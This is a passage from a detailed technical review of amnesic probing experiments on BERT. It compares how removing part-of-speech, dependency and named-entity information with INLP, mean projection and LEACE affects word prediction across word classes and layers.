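Removing coarse tags has a larger excess effect than removing fine tags, 21.27 points against 18.68. Taken literally, this would mean that BERT loses more when it can't tell nouns from verbs than when it also can't tell singular from plural or past from present. That makes no sense, since removing the fine distinctions should remove nearly all of the coarse ones as well.

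The control distorted the comparison. Deleting 675 random directions reduced accuracy to 24.69%, about 20 points above the score of an empty vector. Deleting the fine tags instead reduced it almost to the empty-vector score. The control for coarse tags left accuracy at 54.55%, so deleting those tags could lower accuracy much further relative to the control.

BERT recovers from losing the fine tags by one standard but not by another. With the labels returned, it reaches 59.51%, above its original 56.98%. But it reaches 66.49% with coarse labels, which contain less information, so by that comparison it has lost something that the fine labels can't replace. In the 2020 version of the paper, Elazar and colleagues reported 52.69% for the same control, below the original accuracy. The published text still describes the recovery as incomplete, although the new figure is above the original accuracy.

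### What changes when BERT can't see the word

Deleting coarse tags or named entities lowers BERT's accuracy more than random deletion does. This extra loss is slightly smaller when the word is masked than when it is visible, but BERT's accuracy is also much lower to begin with. As a share of the accuracy left after random deletion, the extra loss from deleting coarse tags is 39% with the word masked and 31% with it visible. For named entities, the shares are 15% and 10%. Both properties took fewer directions to remove in the masked setting, so a larger deletion can't explain the larger proportional loss. Deleting coarse tags harms the prediction of some words much more than others, especially function words such as "and" and "the".

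Phrase boundaries do have a small effect in this setting. Deleting phrase starts lowers accuracy by 0.57 points more than the control does, and deleting phrase ends by 1.08 points more, or roughly one extra mistake in every 175 and 93 tokens respectively. For phrase ends, part of the difference between settings could come from the size of the deletion, which removed 52 directions when the word was hidden and 22 when it was visible. For phrase starts, the numbers were almost equal, at 35 and 36.

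To help judge whether such a small effect is real, the table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between BERT's predictions before and after each deletion.

| Property | Random, word visible | Targeted, word visible | Random, word hidden | Targeted, word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.11 | 8.53 | 7.77 | 7.77 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | 4.61 | 7.63 | 6.10 | 7.26 |
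| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 0.36 | 3.21 | 0.45 | 3.36 |
| Named-entity label | 0.08 | 1.24 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Phrase start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Phrase end | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Deleting phrase boundaries changes BERT's predictions no more than deleting random directions does when the word is visible, but about three times as much when the word is hidden. The accuracy and divergence results therefore agree, and BERT probably uses phrase boundaries slightly at its last layer when it has to guess a word. The changes are still tiny compared with those from deleting coarse tags or named entities.

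In the masked setting, deleting named-entity information changes BERT's predictions about 14 times as much as random deletion does, compared with about seven times for coarse tags. The named-entity ratio is high partly because deleting 95 random directions does little damage, but it still makes the named-entity result hard to attribute to deletion alone.

### Why the figures don't give a ranking

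Elazar and colleagues do not treat the tables as a ranking of what matters most to BERT. They explicitly do not claim that "dependency information is more important than POS", because removing different properties deletes very different portions of the representation. They also suspect that the number of classes contributes to the large gaps between properties, and leave controlling for this to future work.

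They are right to be cautious, because the ranking depends heavily on how the effect is calculated. In the unmasked setting, dependency labels rank first by total drop but fourth by excess effect. When the excess effect is divided by the accuracy left after random deletion, they rank second at 43%, behind fine tags at 78% and ahead of coarse tags at 31% and named entities at 10%. None of these calculations is obviously the correct one.

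Coarse tags, named entities and phrase boundaries rank in the same order by all three calculations and in both settings. This gives more confidence in their ranking, but removing each property also deletes a different amount of the representation. In the masked setting, the excess effect per deleted direction is 0.089 points for both coarse tags and named entities, so coarse tags no longer rank above named entities. Phrase boundaries are still clearly lower, at about 0.02. This is only a rough check, because damage doesn't grow linearly with the number of deleted directions. The texts also differ, since the coarse tags come from newspaper articles and the other two properties from the mixed sources in OntoNotes.

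Elazar and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts which deletions will hurt word prediction. In the unmasked setting, they ranked the properties by probe accuracy and by word-prediction accuracy after deletion. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.085. If the two measures were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero 87% of the time. The researchers concluded that probe accuracy doesn't track a property's importance to the task.

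This is weak evidence because it covers only six properties. The paper's calculation uses accuracy after deletion, which also depends on how many directions have to be removed for each property. Using the excess effect instead gives a correlation of 0.58 between probe accuracy and damage. That is well above zero, but it isn't statistically significant either, because six data points would need a correlation of about 0.89.

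The results for individual properties are stronger evidence against relying on probes than the correlation is. With the word visible, the probe for phrase starts is 26 points more accurate than guessing, but deleting the information it finds doesn't make BERT's word prediction worse. The named-entity probe is only 7 points more accurate than guessing, yet deleting what it finds lowers BERT's accuracy by 9 points more than random deletion does.

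## Do the results survive a more precise way of removing information?

In their 2025 re-run, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP with two methods that delete far fewer directions. With either method, removing dependency labels or part-of-speech tags still hurt BERT's predictions more than random deletion did, but most effects were much smaller. When the word was visible, removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by about 7 points with LEACE, the more precise of the two methods, compared with 87 points with INLP. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech tags now had the largest effect.

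### Why INLP deletes more than its target

INLP's probes are trained to find the widest gap between two classes, so a probe's direction depends mostly or entirely on the tokens nearest the gap. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* gives this as the reason one deletion has so little effect. Most nouns may still lie apart from most verbs afterwards, so the next probe can separate them again.

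The direction may also encode something other than the target property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied representations in which some features encode the property and others encode something correlated with it. They proved that a widest-gap probe will use the correlated features if these help separate the examples nearest the boundary, because using both kinds of feature widens the gap. This happens even when the property's own features are enough to classify every example correctly.

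Suppose the first coordinate of a vector encodes a person's profession and the second encodes gender. A gender probe should use only the second coordinate, but because the two are correlated, it learns the weights (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the probe's direction changes the vectors of two people in the same profession from (1, 2) and (1, −2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that reads profession from the sign of the first coordinate assigned them the same profession before the deletion and assigns them different ones afterward. Amnesic probing would count the new errors as evidence that the classifier had relied on gender, although it never used the gender coordinate.

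Later rounds of INLP seem to do little except shrink the space. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* removed gender from GloVe word vectors and then compared the similarity of word pairs with human judgements. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 over 35 rounds of INLP, but most of the rise came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when a linear classifier could barely detect gender any more. Mean projection alone gave a correlation of 0.385, and following it with 34 random deletions raised this to 0.478 on average. INLP's result falls within the 95% interval for the random deletions, 0.46 to 0.50, so the improvement had little to do with gender.

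### Mean projection

Mean projection calculates the average representation of each class and deletes the direction that separates the averages. In the earlier two-dimensional example, nouns cluster around (2, 1) and verbs around (0, 0). INLP's first deletion left these two centres apart. Mean projection instead deletes the direction (2, 1), which puts both centres at (0, 0) and keeps the dimension at right angles to that direction.

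When a property has more than two classes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take the average of each class and subtract the average of all the other tokens. This gives one direction per class, so 41 for dependency labels. At most 40 of these are independent, because the mean of the class averages, weighted by class size, must equal the overall average. The original INLP experiment deleted 738 directions for the same property.

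That larger number is a poor measure of how much of BERT's representation encodes dependency labels. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) shows that expressing the same representations in different coordinates can change how many rounds an iterative method needs, even though no information is lost and the minimum number of directions to delete stays the same.

### The theorem behind LEACE

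*LEACE* (2023) proves that giving every class the same mean representation is both necessary and sufficient to ensure that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess.

"Better" here means a lower average loss, where the loss is a penalty that depends on how confident the classifier is as well as whether it is right. The theorem covers convex losses, which include the usual ones for training classifiers. With a convex loss, the penalty for an average prediction is never greater than the average of the penalties for the individual predictions. If A and b are the classifier's weights and offset, z is a token's class, μ_z is the mean of that class and μ is the mean of all tokens, then:

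E[L(Ah + b, z)] ≥ E[L(Aμ_z + b, z)] = E[L(Aμ + b, z)]

In the first step, convexity ensures that moving every token to the mean of its class can't increase the classifier's average loss. The second step uses the assumption that all the class means equal μ. The classifier then makes the same prediction for every token, so some constant guess does at least as well.

Conversely, a constant guess can be optimal only when the means are equal. If the mean for nouns differs from the mean for other words, a classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the difference.

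A classifier can have high accuracy without having a low loss. Suppose nine nouns lie at 1 on a number line and a tenth lies at −9, while nine verbs lie at −1 and a tenth lies at 9. Both classes have a mean of zero, but calling every positive number a noun and every negative number a verb gives the right answer for 18 of the 20 words. The theorem still holds because the loss on the two outliers would be large enough to cancel the gain from the other 18. Mean projection is therefore weaker in practice when a few extreme tokens pull a class mean away from the rest of the class. He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee applies to the data used to compute the means and may not hold for new data.

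BERT scores each word with a weighted sum of the representation, so when the class means are equal, the average score for "maps" is the same at nouns as at verbs. BERT may still predict "maps" in the right place, because the word's score can vary from one noun to the next.

### How LEACE keeps the change small

Many edits make the class means equal, including setting every representation to zero. LEACE is the linear edit that does so with the smallest average squared change to the representations:

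r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

The formula first subtracts the overall mean μ from the representation h. The matrix W then whitens the result, rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. The projection Q keeps only the part along the whitened directions that vary with the labels. W⁺ reverses the whitening, returning this part to the original coordinates, and LEACE subtracts the result from h.

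An example in *LEACE* shows why whitening helps. The table uses nouns and verbs for its two classes.

| Class | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Verb | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Noun | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Verb | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The noun mean is (0, 1) and the verb mean is (0, −1), so mean projection deletes the whole second coordinate. But only part of that coordinate depends on the class. The second coordinate minus the first is 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, and LEACE subtracts only this difference from the second coordinate. Both methods make nouns and verbs indistinguishable, but the average squared change to the vectors is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

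LEACE removes far fewer dimensions from BERT's representations than INLP does. When *LEACE* removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT one layer at a time, its method lowered the rank of the representations by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. In another test, LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

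Even the smallest edit that removes a property can damage other information. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) stresses that LEACE is not guaranteed to preserve performance on an unrelated task. For example, if the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.8, deleting one by orthogonal projection shortens the other to 60% of its length. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces a variant called SPLICE, which also preserves the covariance between the representations and a second set of labels. SPLICE could help remove part of speech while keeping dependency labels, but only where the representations encode the two separately. LEACE, INLP and mean projection all leave nonlinear traces of a property in place.

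### The results with the word visible

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used the same treebank and data split as Elazar and colleagues, with 47,095 tokens in the test set. They first trained new probes on the edited representations to check that each property had been removed.

| Property | Majority share (%) | Probe after INLP (%) | Probe after mean projection (%) | Probe after LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
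| Dependency label | 11.44 | 9.73 | 14.33 | 14.33 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | 13.22 | 10.79 | 16.66 | 16.28 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 31.76 | 33.91 | 24.06 | 25.87 |

Before the deletions, the probes scored between about 75% and 92%, so all three methods removed nearly everything a linear probe could use. Mean projection and LEACE left accuracy about three points above the majority share for dependency labels and fine tags. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns loss on the data used for fitting, not accuracy on new data.

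The next table shows how well BERT predicted words after each deletion. Its accuracy beforehand was 94.12%.

| Property | Method | Directions deleted | Random deletion (%) | Targeted deletion (%) | Excess effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 4.67 | 8.74 | −4.07 |
| Dependency label | Mean projection | 41 | 93.98 | 79.49 | 14.49 |
| Dependency label | LEACE | 41 | 93.71 | 86.82 | 6.89 |
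| Fine part-of-speech tag | INLP | 765 | 4.86 | 14.60 | −9.74 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | Mean projection | 45 | 93.85 | 65.39 | 28.46 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | LEACE | 45 | 94.01 | 70.96 | 23.05 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | INLP | 240 | 90.21 | 72.95 | 17.26 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | Mean projection | 12 | 94.05 | 86.87 | 7.18 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | LEACE | 12 | 93.95 | 90.18 | 3.77 |

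Deleting a few dozen random directions barely affects BERT, so a targeted deletion can now lower accuracy much further than the control does. For dependency labels, LEACE has an excess effect of 6.89 points. This is close to the original experiment's 5.26 only by coincidence, because the original control had already eliminated most of BERT's accuracy.

The effect of coarse tags shrinks just as sharply. Their excess effect was 27.73 points in the original experiment, where the control was sound, and LEACE reduces it to about a seventh. Most of the original effect therefore came from deleting directions that INLP did not need to delete to hide the tags from a linear classifier.

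Fine tags have the largest excess effect with both newer methods, both in total and per deleted direction. With LEACE, the effect per direction is 0.51 points for fine tags, 0.31 for coarse tags and 0.17 for dependency labels. Dependency labels have a larger total effect than coarse tags, but a smaller one per direction. It makes sense that fine tags have a larger effect than coarse tags, because to reproduce "maps" rather than "map", BERT has to encode the plural, which the coarse tag NOUN doesn't record.

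Mean projection does more damage than LEACE for every property, although both delete the same number of directions and leave probes with similar accuracy. For dependency labels, the excess effect of mean projection is twice that of LEACE. The extra damage probably comes from deleting useful information that lies along the same directions as the property, like the part of the second coordinate that LEACE preserved in the four-word example. The LEACE figures are therefore the better estimates, but the size of the effect still depends on the method.

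### The failed replication with INLP

The excess effects in the table are negative for dependency labels and fine tags, so INLP failed the random-direction control on both. The fine-tag result does not replicate the finding of Elazar and colleagues, who reported an excess effect of 44.16 points. The failure on dependency labels matters less because the original result was already uninformative.

The two experiments differ mainly in when INLP stopped. It deleted 585 directions for fine tags in the original experiment and 765 in the re-run. Accuracy in the random control therefore fell from 56.47% to 4.86%, while accuracy after targeted deletion hardly changed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to chance factors such as the initial weights of the probes. If so, the apparent importance of fine tags depended partly on how many rounds INLP happened to run. Mean projection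 and LEACE avoid this problem because the number of classes fixes the number of directions in advance.

The INLP result for coarse tags did replicate. With the word hidden, deleting 240 directions gave an accuracy of 33.28% in the original experiment and 33.29% in the re-run.

### The results with the word hidden

When BERT has to guess a masked word, its accuracy before any deletion is 56.98%.

| Property | Method | Directions deleted | Random deletion (%) | Targeted deletion (%) | Excess effect (points) |
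|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 738 | 9.24 | 16.96 | −7.72 |
| Dependency label | Mean projection | 41 | 56.70 | 44.61 | 12.09 |
| Dependency label | LEACE | 41 | 56.54 | 48.20 | 8.34 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | INLP | 900 | 4.67 | 13.94 | −9.27 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | Mean projection | 45 | 56.69 | 34.20 | 22.49 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | LEACE | 45 | 56.58 | 37.60 | 18.98 |
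| Coarse part-of-speech tag | INLP | 240 | 54.29 | 33.29 | 21.00 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | Mean projection | 12 | 56.87 | 48.56 | 8.31 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | LEACE | 12 | 56.74 | 50.44 | 6.30 |

Removing dependency labels with LEACE leaves most of the representation intact and still lowers accuracy by 8.34 points more than random deletion does. This is the first informative result for dependency labels in the masked setting, because the original deletion had emptied the vectors.

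Removing fine tags again has the largest effect, which resolves a puzzle in the original figures, where removing coarse tags had a slightly larger effect. LEACE also lowers BERT's accuracy proportionally more when the word is hidden. As a share of the accuracy left after random deletion, the loss is 34% for fine tags, 15% for dependency labels and 11% for coarse tags, compared with 25%, 7% and 4% when BERT can see the word. BERT seems to need grammatical information more when it has to guess the word than when it can copy it.

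### Does the size of the edit explain the damage?

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how far each method moved the representations by calculating the average cosine similarity between the vectors before and after deletion. A value of 1 means a vector still points the same way, and 0 means it is at right angles to its original direction.

With the word visible, the similarity after INLP was 0.31 for dependency labels, 0.37 for fine tags and 0.80 for coarse tags. It was between 0.80 and 0.91 after mean projection and between 0.89 and 0.95 after LEACE. With the word hidden, it was between 0.47 and 0.75 after INLP, between 0.78 and 0.88 after mean projection, and between 0.86 and 0.93 after LEACE. The rank of the representations followed a similar pattern. With the word visible, it fell by 629 when INLP removed dependency labels and by 31 when LEACE did.

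Deleting the same number of random directions as LEACE leaves a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, so part of LEACE's excess effect could arise because the random edit is smaller than LEACE's.

The re-run's INLP control for coarse tags, which deleted 240 random directions, provides a tougher comparison. In the masked setting, it left a similarity of 0.83, so it changed the vectors more than LEACE did for any property. BERT's accuracy was still 54.29%, compared with 50.44% or less after each LEACE deletion, so the size of the edit can't explain the damage in this setting. With the word visible, deleting 240 random directions left accuracy at 90.21%. LEACE did clearly more damage for dependency labels and fine tags, but it left accuracy at 90.18% for coarse tags, so there is weaker evidence that BERT uses coarse tags when the word is visible.

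### Giving the labels back after a smaller deletion

The re-run also included the gold-label control. The table gives BERT's accuracy with the labels returned.

| Property | INLP, word visible (%) | Mean projection, word visible (%) | LEACE, word visible (%) | INLP, word hidden (%) | Mean projection, word hidden (%) | LEACE, word hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 87.06 | 96.75 | 96.58 | 61.95 | 64.72 | 64.41 |
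| Fine part-of-speech tag | 92.23 | 96.81 | 96.83 | 63.97 | 66.95 | 66.80 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 96.56 | 96.80 | 96.79 | 64.63 | 65.09 | 64.78 |

With the word visible, accuracy returns to almost 97% for every property after mean projection or LEACE, close to what counted as full recovery in the original experiments. After INLP, it stays almost ten points lower for dependency labels and more than four points lower for fine tags, so INLP must have destroyed information that the labels couldn't replace. With the word hidden, fine labels now help BERT more than coarse ones, as they should. In the original experiment, BERT did 7 points better with the coarse labels.

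This control is not very sensitive, though. With the word visible, BERT's accuracy was 17 points lower after INLP deleted coarse tags than after LEACE did, but with the labels returned the two differ by only 0.23 points. Retraining can apparently make up for a lot of extra damage, so we can't tell from this control whether coarse tags contribute 4 points of accuracy or 17.

### What the re-run leaves open

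The published figures come from single runs. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated some experiments, notably those with INLP, and got similar results, but they report no margins of error. If each of the 47,095 test tokens counted as an independent observation, sampling error would shift an accuracy near 90% by only about 0.3 points either way. The smallest LEACE effect, 3.77 points, is far larger. This estimate doesn't cover other sources of variation, such as the data used to fit the deletion or the kind of text tested.

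Dobrzeniecka and colleagues left out named entities and phrase boundaries because they could not get the data. They argue that this lost little, since INLP had not given clear results for these properties and more precise methods were unlikely to do better. That is reasonable for phrase boundaries, where INLP had almost no effect and LEACE would delete only one direction. It is less convincing for named entities, where the original excess effect was between 8 and 10 points in both settings. LEACE would delete at most 18 directions for the 19 entity classes, far fewer than INLP did. The effect would probably shrink, as it did for coarse tags, but the re-run can't show how much would remain.

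## Which words, and which layers, depend on part-of-speech information?

Deleting coarse part-of-speech tags affects some words much more than others. With the word hidden, the 2021 deletion from BERT's last layer lowered accuracy by 24 points overall, but by 74 points on conjunctions and only 9 on nouns. The effect also depends on the layer. With the word visible, deleting the tags did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, and a later experiment with LEACE found its largest effect at the same layer.

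### Function words and content words

Elazar and colleagues grouped the hidden words by their correct coarse part-of-speech tag and measured accuracy for each class. The table leaves out the catch-all class "other", whose percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 tokens.

| Word class | Original accuracy (%) | Random deletion (%) | Targeted deletion (%) | Total drop (points) | Excess effect (points) |
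|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 | 77.66 | 76.97 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 | 73.73 | 68.66 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 | 65.66 | 66.89 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 | 37.06 | 28.70 |
| Adposition | 73.80 | 72.21 | 37.86 | 35.93 | 34.35 |
| Punctuation | 80.71 | 81.02 | 47.03 | 33.68 | 33.99 |
| Adverb | 39.84 | 34.11 | 23.71 | 16.14 | 10.40 |
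| Adjective | 46.41 | 42.63 | 34.56 | 11.85 | 8.07 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 | 11.73 | 9.86 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 | 8.65 | 4.68 |
| Numeral | 40.32 | 40.19 | 33.41 | 6.91 | 6.78 |

When part-of-speech information is removed, the drop is largest for function words, which hold a sentence together but have little meaning of their own, and much smaller for content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. Nouns make up about 32% of the tokens but account for only about 2.7 of the 23.7 points that BERT lost overall. Almost half of the drop for nouns also appears when random directions are deleted instead.

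The targeted deletion hurt accuracy more on function words than on verbs and nouns, and BERT's higher initial accuracy on function words doesn't explain the difference. Relative to the accuracy left after random deletion, accuracy fell by 94% for conjunctions and 80% for determiners and particles, compared with 22% for verbs and 12% for nouns.

Elazar and colleagues point to the size of the word classes. Determiners and conjunctions are closed classes, which rarely gain new words, while nouns and verbs are open classes that keep growing. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* list 43 forms of determiners, including misspellings, and 7,811 forms of common nouns in a collection of English web text. "The" accounts for 49% of all determiners, so someone who knew only that a hidden word was a determiner could guess "the" and be right about half the time. The most frequent common noun, "time",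 accounts for 1.1% of common nouns, so the tag "noun" is almost no help in choosing a word.

Particles are an extreme case, because knowing that a word is a particle leaves very few possible words. In *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset*, the class contains the possessive "'s", the word "to" and verb particles such as "up" in "give up".

Removing part-of-speech information can ruin one prediction but not another. For example, suppose a word's score is the sum of two parts, one for fitting the expected word class and one for fitting the rest of the context.

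| Blank | Candidate | Class part | Context part | Score before | Score after deleting class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria lost ___ old maps | the | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Maria lost ___ old maps | city | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maria lost the old ___ in Lisbon | maps | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Maria lost the old ___ in Lisbon | the | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the first blank, BERT ranks "the" first only because of its part of speech, and "city" ranks above it once that information is removed. At the second blank, the context favours "maps" strongly enough to keep it first without part-of-speech information. This would also explain why pronouns and prepositions lose only about half as much as determiners, although their classes are small too. The part-of-speech tag is the same for "in" and "for", so BERT must already use other information to choose between them.

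Elazar and colleagues report that, in the sentences they inspected, deleting part-of-speech information made BERT predict "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a". They then ran an automatic tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. It tagged 200 of the predicted words as nouns or verbs before the deletion and 3,982, or 31%, afterwards.

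Word frequency is a possible confounder. Function words are among the most common words in English, so removing part-of-speech information may also remove information about how common the hidden word is likely to be. BERT might then stop predicting "the" and "and" partly because it no longer favours common words. The random-direction and gold-label controls cannot rule this out, because part of speech and frequency are closely linked.

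### Deleting one tag at a time

Elazar and colleagues also deleted the distinction between one class and all the others, such as nouns versus everything else. They ran INLP for 60 rounds each time, so every deletion was the same size. This avoids the main problem with comparing parts of speech to dependency labels or named entities.

Removing the determiner distinction lowered BERT's accuracy across all words by 5.94 points, from 56.98% to 51.04%. The drop was 3.86 points when the punctuation distinction was removed, 3.58 for adpositions, 2.69 for conjunctions, 2.02 for pronouns and 1.72 for particles. No other class produced a drop of more than 1.38 points, and the drop for nouns was 1.19. Random deletions lowered accuracy by between 0.49 and 0.93 points, so most of the effect for nouns could come from deletion itself.

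The researchers don't report whether a probe could still find each class after 60 rounds. But incomplete removal seems unlikely to explain the small noun effect, because the two phrase-boundary properties, which are also yes-or-no distinctions, took at most 52 rounds to remove from the masked representations.

Particles rank lower here than in the first table because this measure covers every word, and particles are rare. Under Universal Dependencies, 3% of tokens in the web treebank are particles and 8% are determiners. If newspaper text has a similar share of determiners, BERT would lose about 6.6 points by getting every one wrong. The actual loss of 5.94 points is close to that, although some of it may come from other words.

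### A small check with more precise methods

INLP deletes far more than it needs to, so some of these losses could be side effects. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the analysis by word class in 2025 with mean projection and LEACE. They don't give the number of words in each class, but their round percentages suggest that some samples were very small. Pronouns, for example, drop from 100% to 50% with every method. The last column shows the smallest sample that would produce each row's figures.

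| Word class | Original accuracy (%) | Drop with INLP (points) | Drop with mean projection (points) | Drop with LEACE (points) | Smallest possible sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 53.85 | 16.24 | 5.13 | −0.85 | 117 |
| Verb | 42.31 | 9.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 52 |
| Punctuation | 74.47 | 31.91 | 2.13 | 4.26 | 47 |
| Determiner | 88.24 | 79.41 | 67.65 | 67.65 | 34 |
| Adposition | 56.52 | 21.74 | 0.00 | −8.70 | 23 |
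| Particle | 100.00 | 44.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9 |
| Conjunction | 80.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 | 5 |
| Pronoun | 100.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 2 |

Including adjectives, adverbs and numerals, these samples total 333 words, and BERT originally got 57% of them right. That matches its accuracy on the full test set when the word is masked, so the check almost certainly used the masked setting, even though it appears among the unmasked results.

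By these counts, BERT predicted a net 27 fewer words correctly after LEACE, and 23 of them were determiners. Determiners are the only class with both a large effect and a reasonable number of examples. The damage to nouns, verbs, prepositions and punctuation nearly disappears, which suggests that much of it came from INLP's excess deletions. Particles, the most affected class in 2021, show no loss, and conjunctions show large losses, but with only nine particles and five conjunctions, these results are too weak to overturn the earlier ones. A run over all 47,095 test tokens would settle most of these questions.

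### What later layers can rebuild

All the results so far come from deletions at the last layer. Elazar and colleagues also ran INLP on each earlier layer, deleted the directions it found there, and ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors. They then trained new probes on those later layers to test whether the tags were readable again.

When the word was visible, BERT largely recovered from early deletions. When the researchers deleted the coarse tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After a deletion in the upper layers, they were 17 to 46 points less accurate. This would make sense if the edited vector still encodes which word it stands for, because later layers could work out the tag again from the word, and fewer layers remain to do this after a late deletion.

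When the word was hidden, the pattern reversed, and the tags were harder to recover after deletions in the lower layers. After a deletion at layer 2, probes on the later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always answering "noun". The mask token doesn't reveal the word, so BERT has to infer the tag from the neighbouring words. Deleting the neighbours' tags early may remove information it needs to do this, but Elazar and colleagues offer no explanation and call for more research.

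### Where deletion hurts word prediction most

The researchers next measured how much deleting linguistic information at each layer affected BERT's final predictions, compared with deleting random directions at that layer. When the word was hidden, deleting coarse part-of-speech tags had the largest effect around layer 3 and again at layer 12. When the word was visible, the effect peaked at layer 11, at 40.99 points. Some of the peaks for named entities and phrase boundaries were at other layers.

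Layer 12 probably uses the part-of-speech tags that it receives from layer 11. Deletion at layer 11 leaves BERT only one later layer to compensate, but that alone doesn't explain why its effect stands out, because deletion at layer 12 leaves none and had a smaller excess effect in the same setting, at 27.73 points. Deletion at layer 11 also changes the vectors of neighbouring words, which layer 12 mixes in, so the damage can reach the prediction by more than one route.

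These comparisons are rough because INLP may delete a different number of directions at each layer. The LEACE method avoids this problem. In the 2023 replication on unmasked BERT, *LEACE* found only a mild effect on accuracy up to layer 8, and the largest drop at layer 11.

In the same replication, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. However, INLP removed 20 times as many dimensions as the random control, so the damage at layer 6 could simply reflect the size of the deletion. The 2021 experiment compared INLP with an equal number of random directions and found the same peak as LEACE, at layer 11. Layer 11 is therefore better supported than layer 6 when the word is visible. The peak at layer 3 with the word hidden has weaker support, because the LEACE replication covered only visible words.

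### Does BERT handle parts of speech early?

A late peak seems to contradict a well-known claim by Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, they argued that BERT processes language in the same order as older software, which tagged parts of speech first, then analysed grammar, and then worked out questions such as whom "he" refers to.

Their evidence came from probes on complete sentences, mainly with BERT-large, a 24-layer version of the model. The first probe could read only layer 0, where each token's vector doesn't yet depend on its context. The next could read layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the average layer at which a property becomes readable is:

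E = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

The sums start at layer 1. Parts of speech had the lowest average of the five kinds of information in the main sequence, and the smaller BERT-base showed the same general order.

This average covers only the words that needed context, because 89% of the part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The tag that probes predict from BERT can also change in later layers. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", probes first classified "today" as a common noun, but in higher layers they classified it as a proper noun, part of the name of a television network.

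Elazar and colleagues present their layer 11 result as partly contradicting this account, but the two findings are compatible. Tenney and colleagues measured where a tag becomes readable, while the deletion experiments measured where later computation depends on it. BERT could identify a noun at layer 1, carry that information upwards, and use it at layer 12 to choose a word. Tenney and colleagues themselves warned that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used".

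The deletion results show that BERT still uses part-of-speech information after its early layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that a monolingual and a multilingual model both encode linguistic information in roughly the order of a pipeline, but that part-of-speech information is spread over many layers, with different layers encoding different distinctions between tags.

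Newer models also process function words and content words differently, starting in the early layers. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports that the two groups separate in the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and more recent Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a trained mapping from each layer's vector to word scores to find the layer where the word the model eventually predicts first ranks top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

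Neither study removed any information, so they don't show that these models depend on word class at those layers. Predicting determiners early may not require word-class information. At Pythia's first layer, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top-ranked words, compared with about a third of the final predictions, and Gupta and colleagues found that later layers changed almost 80% of those early predictions. A word such as "the" can rank first early because it is common, before the model has computed that a determiner belongs there.

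## Do larger models and other tasks depend on syntax too?

Like BERT, which has 110 million parameters, models with up to 30 billion parameters predict words much worse without part-of-speech information. BERT and models with up to 32 billion parameters also use grammatical number to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The evidence on question answering is mixed. Experiments on natural language inference have mostly found little effect, though some were unlikely to detect one even if it existed.

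### Removing a property from every layer

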